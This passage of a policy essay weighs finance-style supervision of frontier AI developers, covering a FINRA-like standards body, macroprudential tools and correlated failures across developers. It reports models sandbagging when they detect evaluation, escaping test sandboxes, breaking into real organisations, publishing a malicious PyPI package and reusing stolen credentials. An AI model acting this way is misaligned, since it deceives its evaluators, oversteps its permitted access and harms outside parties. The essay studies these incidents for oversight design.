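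FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who work for them, settles disputes and monitors the markets daily for manipulation and insider trading, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Hassabis and Mehta both want to learn from finance but disagree about which part of it to copy.

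Most of FINRA's work concerns one firm at a time. A broker that follows every rule is in good standing even if a hundred other brokers have made the same bet. FINRA's daily market surveillance is a partial exception because it covers trades by many firms together, but it is meant to detect misconduct, such as price rigging. It would have missed the five banks that all sold the same bond, because they had done nothing wrong. An AI body modeled on FINRA could similarly compare developers and still have no reason to worry about a weakness they all share innocently.

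Hassabis's proposal goes beyond FINRA in one respect. His body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This would help because no company wants to slow down alone, so it answers part of the case for a system-wide supervisor. But the proposal lacks any measure of when to use this power. Mehta's Capability Surge Index has flaws, but it at least tries to define how fast is too fast. The body could not learn much about that from separate verdicts on separate models.

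### Objections to the standards body

The Council on Foreign Relations article on these plans does not object to the FINRA form but warns that bad design choices could ruin it. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

An obvious problem arises when AI companies pay for their own evaluation. The closest precedent is credit rating, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that undermined public trust in 2008. FINRA's safeguard is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest. One proposal would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what "safe" means.

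Secrecy is harder, and FINRA offers no precedent because its examinations have never produced a national security asset. A body that tests frontier models would soon produce one. Its early access to every leading developer's unreleased models would also make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. In the language of financial supervision, the tester would become a common exposure, because one break-in could harm every developer at once. The proposal would divide results into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details.

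They are also skeptical of the tests, because developers keep changing their systems and a certificate for one version may soon mean little. They would rather certify a developer's processes and keep monitoring. They want access to a company's unreleased internal systems, and they would write that access into the same multiyear agreement as the company's funding, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. They also doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept the rulings of an American body that industry pays for, so they would reserve seats for allied governments.

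Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to making participation voluntary at first. According to TechCentral, he argues that the Basel Committee and similar bodies succeeded because countries and firms that ignored them faced real penalties. The problem is harder with Chinese developers, because Hassabis wants to cover their models but doesn't explain how an American body would make them take part.

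None of these critics asks the body to look for links between developers. But the Council on Foreign Relations piece calls for common testing equipment to make different evaluators' results comparable, and anyone studying developers together would first need comparable results.

Hassabis hoped the body he proposed would be running before the end of 2026, but by late November neither it nor the agency Amodei proposed appears to have existed. The Associated Press and Gizmodo reported that Trump and six technology companies instead signed a voluntary accord in September, and that in October Trump chose someone to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

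### Five models that all pass

Suppose the standards body existed and ran the same 1,000 attacks against models from five developers. It would pass any model that stopped at least 97% of them. If each model stopped 98%, 20 attacks would get through on each, and all five models would pass.

These results could occur because the same 20 attacks work on every model, or because a different 20 work on each.

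| | Same 20 attacks work on all five | A different 20 work on each |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against each model | 2% | 2% |
| Models that pass | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks that work on at least one model | 20 | 100 |
| Models open to someone who knows one working attack | 5 | 1 |

An attacker who picks one of the 1,000 attacks at random will get into 0.1 models on average, whether the models' weaknesses are shared or separate. If they are shared, she usually gets into none and occasionally into all five, whereas if they are separate, she succeeds more often but never gets into more than one. Separate weaknesses do less harm if a hospital or bank can switch to another developer's model while the first developer fixes the problem, because shared weaknesses would leave it no safe model to switch to.

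The body could tell the two cases apart without running another test, by comparing its lists of successful attacks. It would need an instruction to make this comparison and a way to warn all five developers before the attack became public. With that small change, Hassabis's plan would cover this kind of failure fairly well, at least for weaknesses that the tests include.

The Fable 5 affair suggests that this problem arises in practice. Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do what had alarmed the US government. If that was true, the government had shut off two models from one company while the same ability remained available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim, but a body that had also tested its rivals' models could have checked it.

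Even this improved version would miss other failures across developers. Hassabis's review begins when a company is about to release a model, so it would not catch a weakness in research agents that several developers use only internally, unless the body gained the wider access that its critics recommend. Model tests would not reveal a breach at a cloud provider that several developers rent from, or problems that start when agents from different companies interact after release. Because all the developers would be preparing for the same tests, they might all neglect whatever the tests left out.

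### Protecting the banks instead

Financial regulators have mostly started with the firms that use AI rather than those that develop it. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) give the most careful account of this position in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They wrote it for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the stability of the whole financial system.

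One argument for supervising AI users by sector is that the risks to the financial system come from choices about how to use AI and aren't inherent to it. As with other technologies, financial regulation covers a bank's use of AI but not AI itself. Supervising users is also more practical because the EU's macroprudential authorities have no power over AI providers, which are not financial institutions and mostly operate from outside the EU.

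This is macroprudential supervision in the full sense, but the system it protects is finance. The report crosses 11 existing features of AI, and two that AI might acquire later, with five sources of systemic risk in the financial sense:

- liquidity mismatches, where a firm's funding can leave faster than it can sell its assets
- common exposures
- connections between firms
- a lack of substitutes for an important service
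- leverage, meaning heavy borrowing, which magnifies booms and slumps

Five of the results show the range.

| Feature of AI | Sources of risk it adds to | One way it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | All 5 | Supervisors can't see how firms are indirectly connected |
| Few providers | 4 | Firms can't easily leave a provider that is in trouble |
| Similar models | 4 | Many firms react to news in the same way |
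| Unsettled legal status | 1 | A court ruling makes a widely used tool unusable |
| Too complex to explain | 1 | A surprising flaw makes everyone abandon positions at once |

The entry on similar models resembles the example of the five banks. Suppose many banks use agents built on the same few models. The agents interpret news in similar ways, so the banks end up with similar investments, and borrowing amplifies their combined reaction. When somebody discovers that the underlying model is wrong, the banks all try to exit those investments at once. Cecchetti and colleagues note that traditional stress tests capture this poorly because they map what banks owe one another. They also point out that herding is older than AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and the four largest suppliers of financial risk software already have more than half the market.

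The table records only whether the researchers judged that a link exists. They acknowledge this and say that a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. A regulator can therefore use the table as a list of places to look, but not to decide how worried to be.

They think regulators' existing tools would mostly work here after some adjustment: different capital and liquidity requirements, better circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices move too fast), labels on products that use AI, and more staff and computing power for supervisors. They also want AI providers to bear an appropriate share of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with their point that financial authorities can't regulate those providers.

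### Twelve practices and a working group

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) turns the same approach into advice for individual firms. The 10 June draft offers a menu of 12 practices. Four cover who in a firm is responsible for AI and how the board oversees its use. Six cover the life of an AI system, from assessing its risks and choosing a model to testing it and keeping a human in charge. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers, including the danger of depending on too few of them.

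The practices are not an international standard. When the board launched the consultation, it said it had not developed them for the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help with those risks. It planned to publish a final version in October 2026.

Advice to single firms about their suppliers has limits. A bank can count how many of its own services depend on one developer and arrange an alternative, but it can't tell whether 40 other banks have picked the same developer or the same alternative. The Financial Stability Board encourages firms and supervisors to share information, but it offers a set of options and doesn't require anyone to report.

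In his letter introducing the *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), Bessent describes the council's working group on AI. The group is to monitor risks to financial stability from the adoption of AI, find ways for AI to make the financial system more resilient, suggest uses of AI to regulators, and identify rules that hinder firms from adopting it. Three of these four tasks promote the use of AI. A separate FSOC project prepares for cyberattacks and for disruption at critical service providers, which might include an AI company. Both efforts are concerned with what happens to finance.

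### Bailey's request

Andrew Bailey raised similar concerns in his letter to the G20, which the Financial Stability Board published on 31 August 2026, but he asked for more. Much of the letter was about making financial firms more resilient. He told them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in the Hindustan Times, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his concern that highly concentrated outside suppliers could turn a cyberattack into a loss of confidence across the financial system.

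He also wrote that many countries lack protocols to manage how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models. According to the Financial Stability Board's summary (2026), he called on governments to support safe and responsible release as a priority. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* takes this to mean moving safety controls to developers, so that they have adequate testing and security in place before banks have to cope with the results.

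Bailey's view matters because he is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the body that wrote the 12 practices. He has good reason to believe in protecting banks, but he evidently doesn't think it is enough. His deputy governor Sarah Breeden had taken a similar position in June, when she signaled a need for AI-specific rules because existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

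Bailey was still some way from Mehta's position. Controls on release could mean checking each model separately, as Hassabis wants, with nobody comparing the results. The Financial Stability Board also can't impose such controls, because its decisions aren't binding, and it said only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate. On 26 November Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test models before and after release, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Testing after release would at least give someone a chance to notice problems that appear only when many people use several models.

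### Frontier AI in the 2027 test

The Bank of England has the most concrete plan for protecting users. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 cyber and operational resilience test will include a frontier AI scenario. This kind of stress test assesses whether services such as payments and account access can keep running, rather than whether a bank has enough equity. It will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to an AI-related disruption and restore services.

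The Bank was already working on related problems. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, and regulators planned a December exercise in coordinating their response to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents. A forum set up in July lets financial firms with access to advanced models share what they learn with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. British regulators are also consulting on detailed expectations for cyber resilience, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) notes that the proposals create no new rules.

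Most financial firms seem to think there is a risk to prepare for. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding financial firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The survey measures opinion, and "moderate" is a broad category. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November gives a more specific reason for concern, which is that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single AI agents and groups of them, while common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

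Protecting users in this way has an advantage over reviewing models because it doesn't depend on developers' cooperation or on knowing which model will cause trouble. A bank that can rebuild its systems after an attack is better off whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one, or one that anybody can download. The test should also reveal a failure that hits many banks through one shared supplier.

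Supervising AI use in banking would do less about failures that begin elsewhere. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of a faulty AI system in an energy grid or telecom network that paralyzes digital payments and causes a financial crisis. A bank regulator would see the payments stop but would have no authority over the grid's AI or the company that built it. The banks' preparations would also not protect a hospital using the same faulty model.

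Even within finance, a test's result depends heavily on its scenario. Suppose a bank uses one developer's model to screen payments and keeps a second developer's model as a backup. If only the first model fails in the test, the bank switches to the backup and does well, but if both models have the same weakness, the backup fails too. The Bank of England can test either scenario, but it would need evidence from the developers to know which is realistic.

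## The case against taking finance as the model

Hassabis, Bessent and Mehta want to copy different parts of financial regulation. Other people doubt that any part of it suits AI companies.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accuse Washington of governing technology with laws written for other industries. They argue that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and on a government agency that approves what it does, and that an AI version would have neither. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also writes that "Congress cannot copy and paste FINRA into the AI context." Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, while Cato wants several small private bodies under existing agencies.

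Both pieces are about FINRA and don't discuss macroprudential tools, but the point about foundations probably applies more strongly to those tools. A macroprudential supervisor of banks works largely from reports that each bank already files with its ordinary supervisor. American AI developers have no equivalent federal supervisor, though California and New York have made a start by passing laws that require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials.

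The most specific list of what AI lacks comes from Mehta, who names four ways in which his own analogy breaks down.

### What banks have and AI developers don't

A bank's assets equal its debts plus its equity. After the bond fell, a supervisor could have caught any of the five banks that still claimed equity of 5 by subtracting its debts from its assets. There is no such equation for AI capability. Computing power is the closest thing to a checkable measure, since a cloud provider's records could confirm how much a developer rented, but two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in what they can do. Mehta replies that the risk weights in bank rules are estimates too, and that regulators still find them useful. That is true, but a bank's bad estimates eventually show up as losses in its accounts.

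Treating safety precautions as capital has a deeper problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* examines the tools of bank regulation one at a time and finds that the capital layer "does not transfer at all". AI harms come in several kinds that don't reduce to one number, some are irreversible, and protection against one kind can't replace protection against another. A bank's equity absorbs a loss equally well whether the cause is bad mortgages or a rogue trader. Strict network isolation may keep an agent from breaking out, but it doesn't stop a model from telling a user how to make a pathogen.

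Mehta's buffers already consist of controls such as isolation and audits, so they are close to the containment the paper recommends in place of capital. But their required size can't be calculated the way a bank's capital can. Each of the five banks needed exactly 2 of new equity to get back to its 5% ratio, whereas nobody can say how many weeks of testing would make up for a doubling of a model's damage score.

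Banks also have creditors who watch them. After Lehman failed, investors pulled back from similar firms at once, and in calmer times the price of a bank's debt gives supervisors a daily reading of its risk. Mehta says nothing comparable reprices the risk of an AI developer. Investors value these companies mainly for their expected profits, and harm to strangers counts only if it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Publishing standard safety figures would therefore put less pressure on a developer than Basel's disclosure rules put on a bank. The lack of a market signal matters less to a supervisor trying to spot a slow build-up of risk, because market prices were never much help with that. Crockett had noticed that the usual indicators look best near the peak of the financial cycle.

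AI also moves faster than credit, with cycles that Mehta puts at weeks to quarters rather than several years. Under Basel III, regulators normally give banks up to a year's notice of a higher counter-cyclical buffer. A developer can release several new models in a year, so a committee working at that pace couldn't restrain a surge.

But only the build-up is slow in finance. The crises that follow have always been fast, and supervisors have ways of handling them. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), the economist Jon Danielsson expects AI to shorten financial crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and proposes that central banks announce in advance the conditions under which they will step in automatically. Mehta's danger thresholds work similarly, tightening controls as soon as a model crosses one. Supervisors can also share information quickly. By 20 April 2026 the Financial Stability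 Board was gathering what its members knew about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an industry-funded body could update its tests faster than federal rulemaking allows, with the government deciding what becomes binding. AI's speed is therefore a stronger objection to slow, case-by-case decisions than to supervision itself. But rules set in advance have to be right from the start, so they depend more on measurement, which is the weakest part of AI oversight.

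Finally, AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. Much of the damage in a bank run comes from panic, which a central bank can often end by lending freely, and sometimes just by promising to step in. Danielsson argues that if traders know the central bank will act once prices fall by a certain amount, they have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. Nobody can make a similar promise about a stolen model or an engineered pathogen.

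The nearest equivalent to a financial backstop is an off switch, as when Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight in June. That works for a model on the developer's servers but can't stop a copy that somebody has downloaded or stolen. Danielsson adds that shutting down an AI system may cause more disruption when other systems depend on it. Mehta rightly concludes that the lack of a backstop makes prevention more important, but that doesn't make the preventive tools work any better.

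| Financial tool | What AI lacks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Capital buffer | A balance sheet, and a reserve that covers any loss | Specific controls for specific dangers |
| Public disclosure | Creditors who reprice the risk | Figures that regulators, customers and researchers can compare |
| Counter-cyclical buffer | Time to deliberate and give notice | Tighter controls at preset thresholds |
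| Emergency lending | Damage that money can repair | Turning off models on the developer's servers |
| Living will | Nothing essential | A plan for shutting down a model and finding what depends on it |
| Collecting data from every firm | A history of standard reports | Most of it, once developers report |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* reaches a similar result for how a bank organizes its own risk management. A register of AI agents, separate teams for building and auditing them, and design reviews all carry over. The paper finds that the reverse stress test, which starts from a catastrophe and works back to its possible causes, is more useful for AI than for banks.

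### Why the work is hard even with banks

The tools that carry over mostly help a supervisor watch the whole sector. Danielsson thinks this is very difficult even in finance, and he argues the point most fully in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), written with Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. The paper examines how much of a financial authority's work AI could do. Danielsson and Uthemann are fairly optimistic about microprudential work, where data are plentiful, rules are stable and mistakes do little damage, but macroprudential work has none of these advantages.

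One reason is that crises are rare. A typical OECD country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of crisis years and raises a false alarm in 10% of calm ones. In 430 years of records from such countries, it would catch 9 of the 10 crisis years and raise false alarms in 42 of the 420 calm years, so more than four in five of its warnings would be wrong. A real supervisor watches many signals, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect most of the alerts to be false.

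Crises also differ in their details, even though they share the same deep causes: heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and ignorance of who holds what. Supervisors need the details to know which data to collect. In 2008 nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the bundles of loans that banks had cut up and sold. The authorities realized only afterwards that subprime mortgages inside those bundles were the main channel of the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, because the authorities would otherwise have prevented them.

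People also change their behavior in response to rules. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Banks adapt to each new rule, so data from before the rule mislead, and nobody can observe how banks will behave in a crisis until one arrives. Danielsson describes a bank hit by a shock as choosing whether to run or stay. The right choice is whichever one the other banks make, so each bank tries to guess what the majority will do and do it first, and those guesses are hard to predict from data collected in calm years.

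Rarity is an even bigger problem for AI, because there has been no disaster across many developers to learn from. But an AI tester can try the same attack on five developers' models and repeat it after every update, while a bank supervisor can't start a small run to see who withdraws their money. AI supervisors also have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, compared with thousands of banks. Danielsson's argument therefore seems to apply only in part to weaknesses in the models themselves.

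It carries over better to the companies. Mehta worries that developers facing stricter controls after a milestone will race to reach it sooner or conceal their progress. He would raise requirements gradually, audit developers and penalize misreporting, but nobody knows how developers would respond. Tests of models have a similar weakness. Mehta cites research in which frontier models deliberately underperformed when they recognized that they were being evaluated. A bond, by contrast, pays the same whether or not an examiner is looking at it. Testing gives AI supervisors evidence that bank supervisors can't get, but that evidence could be unreliable if models behave differently under test.

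### Numbers that look too solid

Mehta raises the objection that his own scheme could give false assurance. A critic could say that his metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and that the scheme would borrow banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work. A minister told that the sector's score had fallen by a tenth might then relax for no good reason.

Mehta's damage score shows how this could happen. Because reach is one of the factors multiplied together, a powerful model in a sealed test environment scores close to zero. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in such an environment, then posted its results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the model's reach rating was 0.01 inside the environment and 0.5 outside, its damage score would have risen fiftyfold in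 an hour. Mehta foresaw this problem and sets a minimum reach rating for very capable models, but choosing the right minimum requires another guess.

Mehta answers the general objection by saying he borrows the function of Basel's tools, not their form. He proposes calibrating the metrics and trying to falsify them in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

This is the right attitude, but the exercises he describes wouldn't test the metrics very well. They would measure how quickly people sort a report, whether they adopt the fixes, how long an intruder goes unnoticed and how good the disclosure is. Poor results could show that the reporting system is too slow, but not whether a model with twice the damage score does twice the damage. To test that, somebody would have to record scores in advance and compare them with later incidents across many models. Mehta also proposes standard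 tables so that any trained evaluator would give a model the same ratings, but those ratings could all be wrong.

The Council on Foreign Relations article says that AI test results often come without any statement of their uncertainty. It recommends a more modest remedy, which is for a new standards body to say plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Mehta would attach confidence intervals to his ratings. That helps until someone uses the ratings to sort companies into tiers, because a developer is either designated or not, however uncertain its rating. For now, a coordinator could reasonably use the scores to decide where to look first, but loosening a control because a score had fallen would be much riskier.

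### Capture by the companies

A supervisor that oversees a few very large companies may come to serve them, even if its measurements are good. Steele warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. The heads of several of these companies, including Altman and Musk, spoke well of Hassabis's plan, but this is weak evidence that the plan would serve them, since a company may sincerely want sensible rules.

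A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers is better evidence of the risk of regulatory capture. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the leaked text would have overridden state laws on incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Other companies may prefer to have no regulator at all. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

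Mehta's safeguards are waiting periods before officials can join a developer, public records of private meetings, rule-making panels with outside members, and technical experts on the supervisor's own staff. Strict conflict-of-interest rules make it hard to hire those experts, because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. If a supervisor turns away everyone with ties to the industry, it may have nobody who can check a developer's claims.

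Compliance costs could also protect the largest developers from competition. An audit team that costs $20 million a year is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but unaffordable for one with $20 million. Mehta would put the heaviest requirements on designated developers and offer smaller ones grants, free compliance software and supervised trials under lighter rules. This seems a good solution for most small companies, but it would help less for a challenger just below the threshold, which would face the full requirements just as it began to catch up. Lighter rules for small developers also conflict with Bremmer and Suleyman's view that safety depends on the worst-governed company.

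### Abuse by the state

A government might also use the supervisor against the companies. Mehta suggests that safety reports in the United States could go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, a restriction that, like the controls on Anthropic, lasted only weeks. The government evidently doesn't need a coordinator to coerce a developer, since none existed at the time, but regular reports on every developer's weaknesses would have given it more grounds for doing so.

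A milder version of this dispute arose in finance when FINRA proposed a data-collection system called CARDS. Peirce and Johnson, then at the Mercatus Center, objected that it would lead to monitoring and micromanagement of investors' portfolios, and raised concerns about security and privacy. Reports on AI systems would be more sensitive than brokerage records.

The safeguards in Mehta's plan vary in strength. Courts could review a designation, but that would not by itself stop an order under export-control law. The reports would exclude model weights and user data, but they would include transcripts and records of working exploits, which an intelligence agency might want more. The expiry date is stronger protection, although a legislature that approved of the abuse could renew the scheme. Mehta also wants an oversight board, with seats for developers and civil society, and published reports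 on which data the coordinator has used. These might at least expose misuse. He accepts that a hostile government could inherit a system that companies had joined voluntarily, so he would build the protections into the pilot from the start.

The Cato Institute expects that an AI body with the power to set standards, investigate companies and punish them would outgrow its original limits, as the SEC did. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, while the SEC held power in reserve, which its chairman William O. Douglas called a shotgun "behind the door". After self-regulation fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and the agency gradually took over decisions that the exchanges had once made. Cato concedes that some of this expansion was justified.

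Cato would therefore split the evaluation of AI risks among several bodies. One private body might evaluate cyber risks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another might evaluate biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. Only the government could impose penalties or block a release without further review. This would limit the harm from any one body's capture or abuse, and a cyber body that tested every developer could still notice a weakness they all shared. But Cato also wants evaluators to compete, so each might test only some developers. A breach at a shared cloud provider could also affect several fields without falling under any of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would give all the bodies a common technical baseline, would be the natural place to combine their findings, but that would recreate part of the central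 supervisor Cato wants to avoid.

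## Do failures at different AI developers happen together?

Much of the case for a system-wide supervisor depends on whether AI developers tend to fail together. If their failures are unrelated, competent checks on each company would deal with most of the danger, and comparing the companies would add little. But two groups of developers can look equally safe when each company is assessed separately and still differ greatly in how often their members fail together.

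### The same 5% risk, with and without a shared flaw

Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more developers fail in the same year is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.12\%$$

Now suppose that all five rely on the same software, and that in 4% of years it has a flaw that gives each of them an 80% chance of failing. Averaged over all years, the flaw alone gives a developer a 3.2% yearly chance of failing. To keep its total risk at 5%, its chance of failing in a year without the flaw has to be about 1.9%. Three or more developers fail in 94% of the years with the flaw and almost never in other years, so the yearly chance of three or more failing is about 4% × 94%, or 3.8%.

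| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer fails | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of failures per year | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one developer fails | 23% | 13% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.12% | 3.8% |
| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 3.2 million | 1.3% |
| If one fails, chance that a given rival also fails | 5% | 52% |

Anyone who reviews a single developer sees a company that fails about once in 20 years in both columns. A longer record wouldn't help, because that company's chance of failing is 5% every year in either case. The reviewer might find the flaw itself, but would then need to know whether the other four companies had it too. The difference shows up only when somebody compares several developers' records.

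The group with the shared flaw has at least one failure in 13% of years, compared with 23% for the independent group, because its failures cluster in the same years. Someone who judged safety by the number of years without a failure would wrongly conclude that the group with the shared flaw is safer.

It would take a long time to learn from disasters alone which group is the real one. Even with the shared flaw, about two decades in three would have no year in which three developers failed. The evidence therefore has to come from smaller incidents and from tests of the models.

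The numbers here are invented, and the result depends on both how much the developers share and how likely a shared flaw is to make each one fail. If that likelihood were 30% instead of 80%, the chance of three or more failures would be about 0.7%, which is still six times the figure for independent failures.

### One testing company, four developers

The closest real case is a fault at Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several leading developers before release. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In a typical test, the model plays a hacker who must retrieve hidden information from a fictional company inside a closed network.

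In some of these tests in 2026, the models could reach the internet, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's had been told that they couldn't. In one scenario, Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. A few models went to the real site, took it for part of the exercise and broke in.

Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The report names Irregular as the partner in all three cases. On 4 August, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reported a break-in caused by the same mix-up over a name. Meta confirmed a case that week.

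Google was the last of the developers to disclose an incident, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Irregular told Sabin that the incidents had the same cause as those at the other developers.

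How to count the failures is disputed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them all to one evaluation scenario and concludes that they are "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared root cause doesn't make several incidents one.

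Anthropic's account supports Woodward. Its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and in the third it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company it had no reason to attack. All three scenarios were connected to the open internet.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, distinguishes between four developers independently losing control of their models, which would reveal something about what models can do, and one badly configured test environment, which is a supplier management problem. The Irregular cases are therefore weak evidence that the four companies separately lost control of their models, but good evidence that they had a common exposure.

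According to Irregular, the fault caused trouble in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But developers run many of these simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a developer would need about 16,000 runs to have an 80% chance of at least one incident, the probability used in the example. A flaw that is very unlikely to cause trouble in a given run can therefore still be likely to affect most of the developers that share it.

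Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April but found the problem only on 23 July, when a separate failure at OpenAI led it to begin searching its records. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the problem either. Anthropic told Irregular, a private supplier, on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. The news passed between rivals in two days without a public coordinator, which counts somewhat against the need for one.

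People outside these companies learned much less. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company would not say whether other clients had the same problem, although Irregular later said it had already notified all the relevant developers in late July. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, which was about the best clue the public had for six weeks.

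A shared supplier can also fail by stopping its service. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation while it investigated, so the developers that relied on it lost the same safety check at once. Testing companies tend to work under the same deadlines. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for the fault, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

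Switching to another tester might not remove the exposure. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff during tests involving a different company, Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data. The common factor may be testing capable agents near the live internet, which Irregular itself says is related to many recent incidents at several organizations.

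### Suppliers that everyone uses

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets, prompted Anthropic's search. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated internal test by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then reached Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the breach involved four accounts at four outside services.

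The SC Media commentary and Anthropic both warn against equating the OpenAI breach with the Irregular cases. OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that someone had left open. The breach also started at one developer, so it isn't an example of several developers failing together.

The breach matters here because many companies download from Hugging Face and could be harmed if someone damaged or altered what it stores. The accounts by OpenAI, Anthropic and SC Media describe no such harm to another frontier developer. The breach therefore shows that one developer's failure can reach a supplier that many others use, but not that it can spread from the supplier to those others.

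One of Anthropic's incidents is a small example of the second half. The malicious package went onto PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a scanner at a security company that Claude had not known existed, and Claude used the credentials it obtained to get further into that company's systems.

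Anthropic doesn't report that any of the 15 systems belonged to another AI developer. But AI companies also install software from PyPI, so the same accident could have reached one of them. Cloud providers and data vendors could expose several developers in a similar way, but as Mehta concedes, nobody has the measurements to estimate how much.

### When models give the same wrong answers

Developers might fail together even without a common supplier if their models have learned the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this mainly with exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

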